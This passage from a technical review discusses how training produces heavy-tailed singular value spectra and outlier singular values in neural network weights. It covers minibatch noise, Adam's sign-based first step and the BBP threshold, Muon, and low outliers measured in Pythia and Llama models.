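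Heavy tails can arise in more than one way. Park, Bocchi and colleagues sketch how minibatch noise could cause them. Near a minimum, noise moves the weights furthest along flat directions. If a direction has curvature $h$, the spread of the weights along it is proportional to $1/h^2$. If the density of curvatures near zero behaves like $h^\beta$, the density of large eigenvalues falls as

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-(3+\beta)/2}.$$

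They call the derivation highly heuristic. They attribute the tail to noise and the flatness of the loss, and the separate outliers to the teacher.

*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) starts from the finding that heavy tails form even without minibatch noise. Large steps on the full dataset first create an outlier, and later steps spread the bulk into a tail. If training usually follows this order, the BBP theorem could describe its first steps even in a network whose final spectrum has no clear bulk.

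### Adaptive optimisers

The theory mostly assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or one of its variants. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. The first step therefore changes every weight by almost exactly the learning rate $\eta$, and the sign of each weight's gradient determines only the direction of the change.

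For a gradient that is exactly rank one, $ab^\top$, the signs also form a rank-one matrix, $\mathrm{sign}(a)\,\mathrm{sign}(b)^\top$. Its strength after multiplication by the step size is

$$s = \eta\sqrt{ND} .$$

In a 1,000 × 1,000 layer with $\eta = 0.001$, the singular value of the first Adam step is 1, which is exactly the BBP threshold for $\sigma = 1$. A single step of a common size could therefore bring an outlier to the point of emerging, however small the gradient was. The outlier's direction would be distorted, because the first step keeps only the signs of the gradient. If the entries of $b$ follow a bell curve, the squared cosine between $b$ and its signs is $2/\pi$, so even a very strong outlier would have a squared overlap of only about 0.64 with $b$.

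Minibatch noise complicates this because Adam also enlarges gradient entries that contain no information. If the signs of the update entries were all random and independent at every step, the updates would add noise of scale $\eta\sqrt{DT}$ after $T$ steps. In the same layer, the added noise would equal the initial noise after 1,000 steps. Momentum and real gradients change these numbers, but we can't safely assume that the bulk stays fixed or shrinks under Adam.

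Proofs for Adam are recent and need strong assumptions. Liu proves that the first step creates an outlier when Adam uses only the signs of the gradient entries, but also that Adam's update rule alone does not force the spectrum to spread. A tail appears if the updates spread over the singular directions in a measurable way. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves when the tail appears for full-batch Adam in a Gaussian model, and explicitly does not claim that Adam must always produce heavy tails.

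An outlier can also affect learning in other directions. *Spectra* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a few dominant gradient directions inflate Adam's estimate of the gradient size, which shrinks the updates in all other directions. Separate outliers don't interact this way in the linear model, where the student learns every direction at the same relative rate.

The choice of optimiser also changes how many directions stand out. On the same TinyStories model, Xu found that the strongest gap came after the second update direction with AdamW and after the first with Muon, which makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. Muon's updates are not low-rank, so we can't apply the theorem to a single update by treating it as a weak signal added to noise.

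### Inside deeper layers

In a deep layer, the input directions depend on what earlier layers have learned, so there is no fixed teacher direction to compare with. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) instead measures how much a layer's singular vectors overlap with the main directions of variation in its input activations. It tracks this overlap through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints.

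The overlap with the activations was absent at initialisation. During training, it increased strongly in the query, key and value matrices of one block, while in the attention output matrix it rose and later fell. In the feed-forward matrices, an overlap also developed among the smallest singular values late in training. Some non-square matrices in Llama models had outliers below the lower edge of the bulk, and these also overlapped with the activations. Deleting small singular values as noise, as Staats and colleagues did in image classifiers, could therefore remove information from a language model.

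The standard theorem doesn't produce such low outliers. In a matrix with fewer rows than columns, adding an independent rank-one signal can't push a singular value below the bulk. Training can do so by cancelling noise. In the two-layer linear student with output scale $\gamma$, training replaces one random row of the first layer with $\gamma v$. That row creates an outlier below the bulk if

$$\gamma < \sigma\sqrt{1-\sqrt r} .$$

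For $r = 0.25$, the student has a low outlier when $\gamma$ is below $0.71\sigma$. The outlier's left singular vector then lies mostly along the output weights $u$. The student has learned the whole task, although no singular value ever rises above the bulk.
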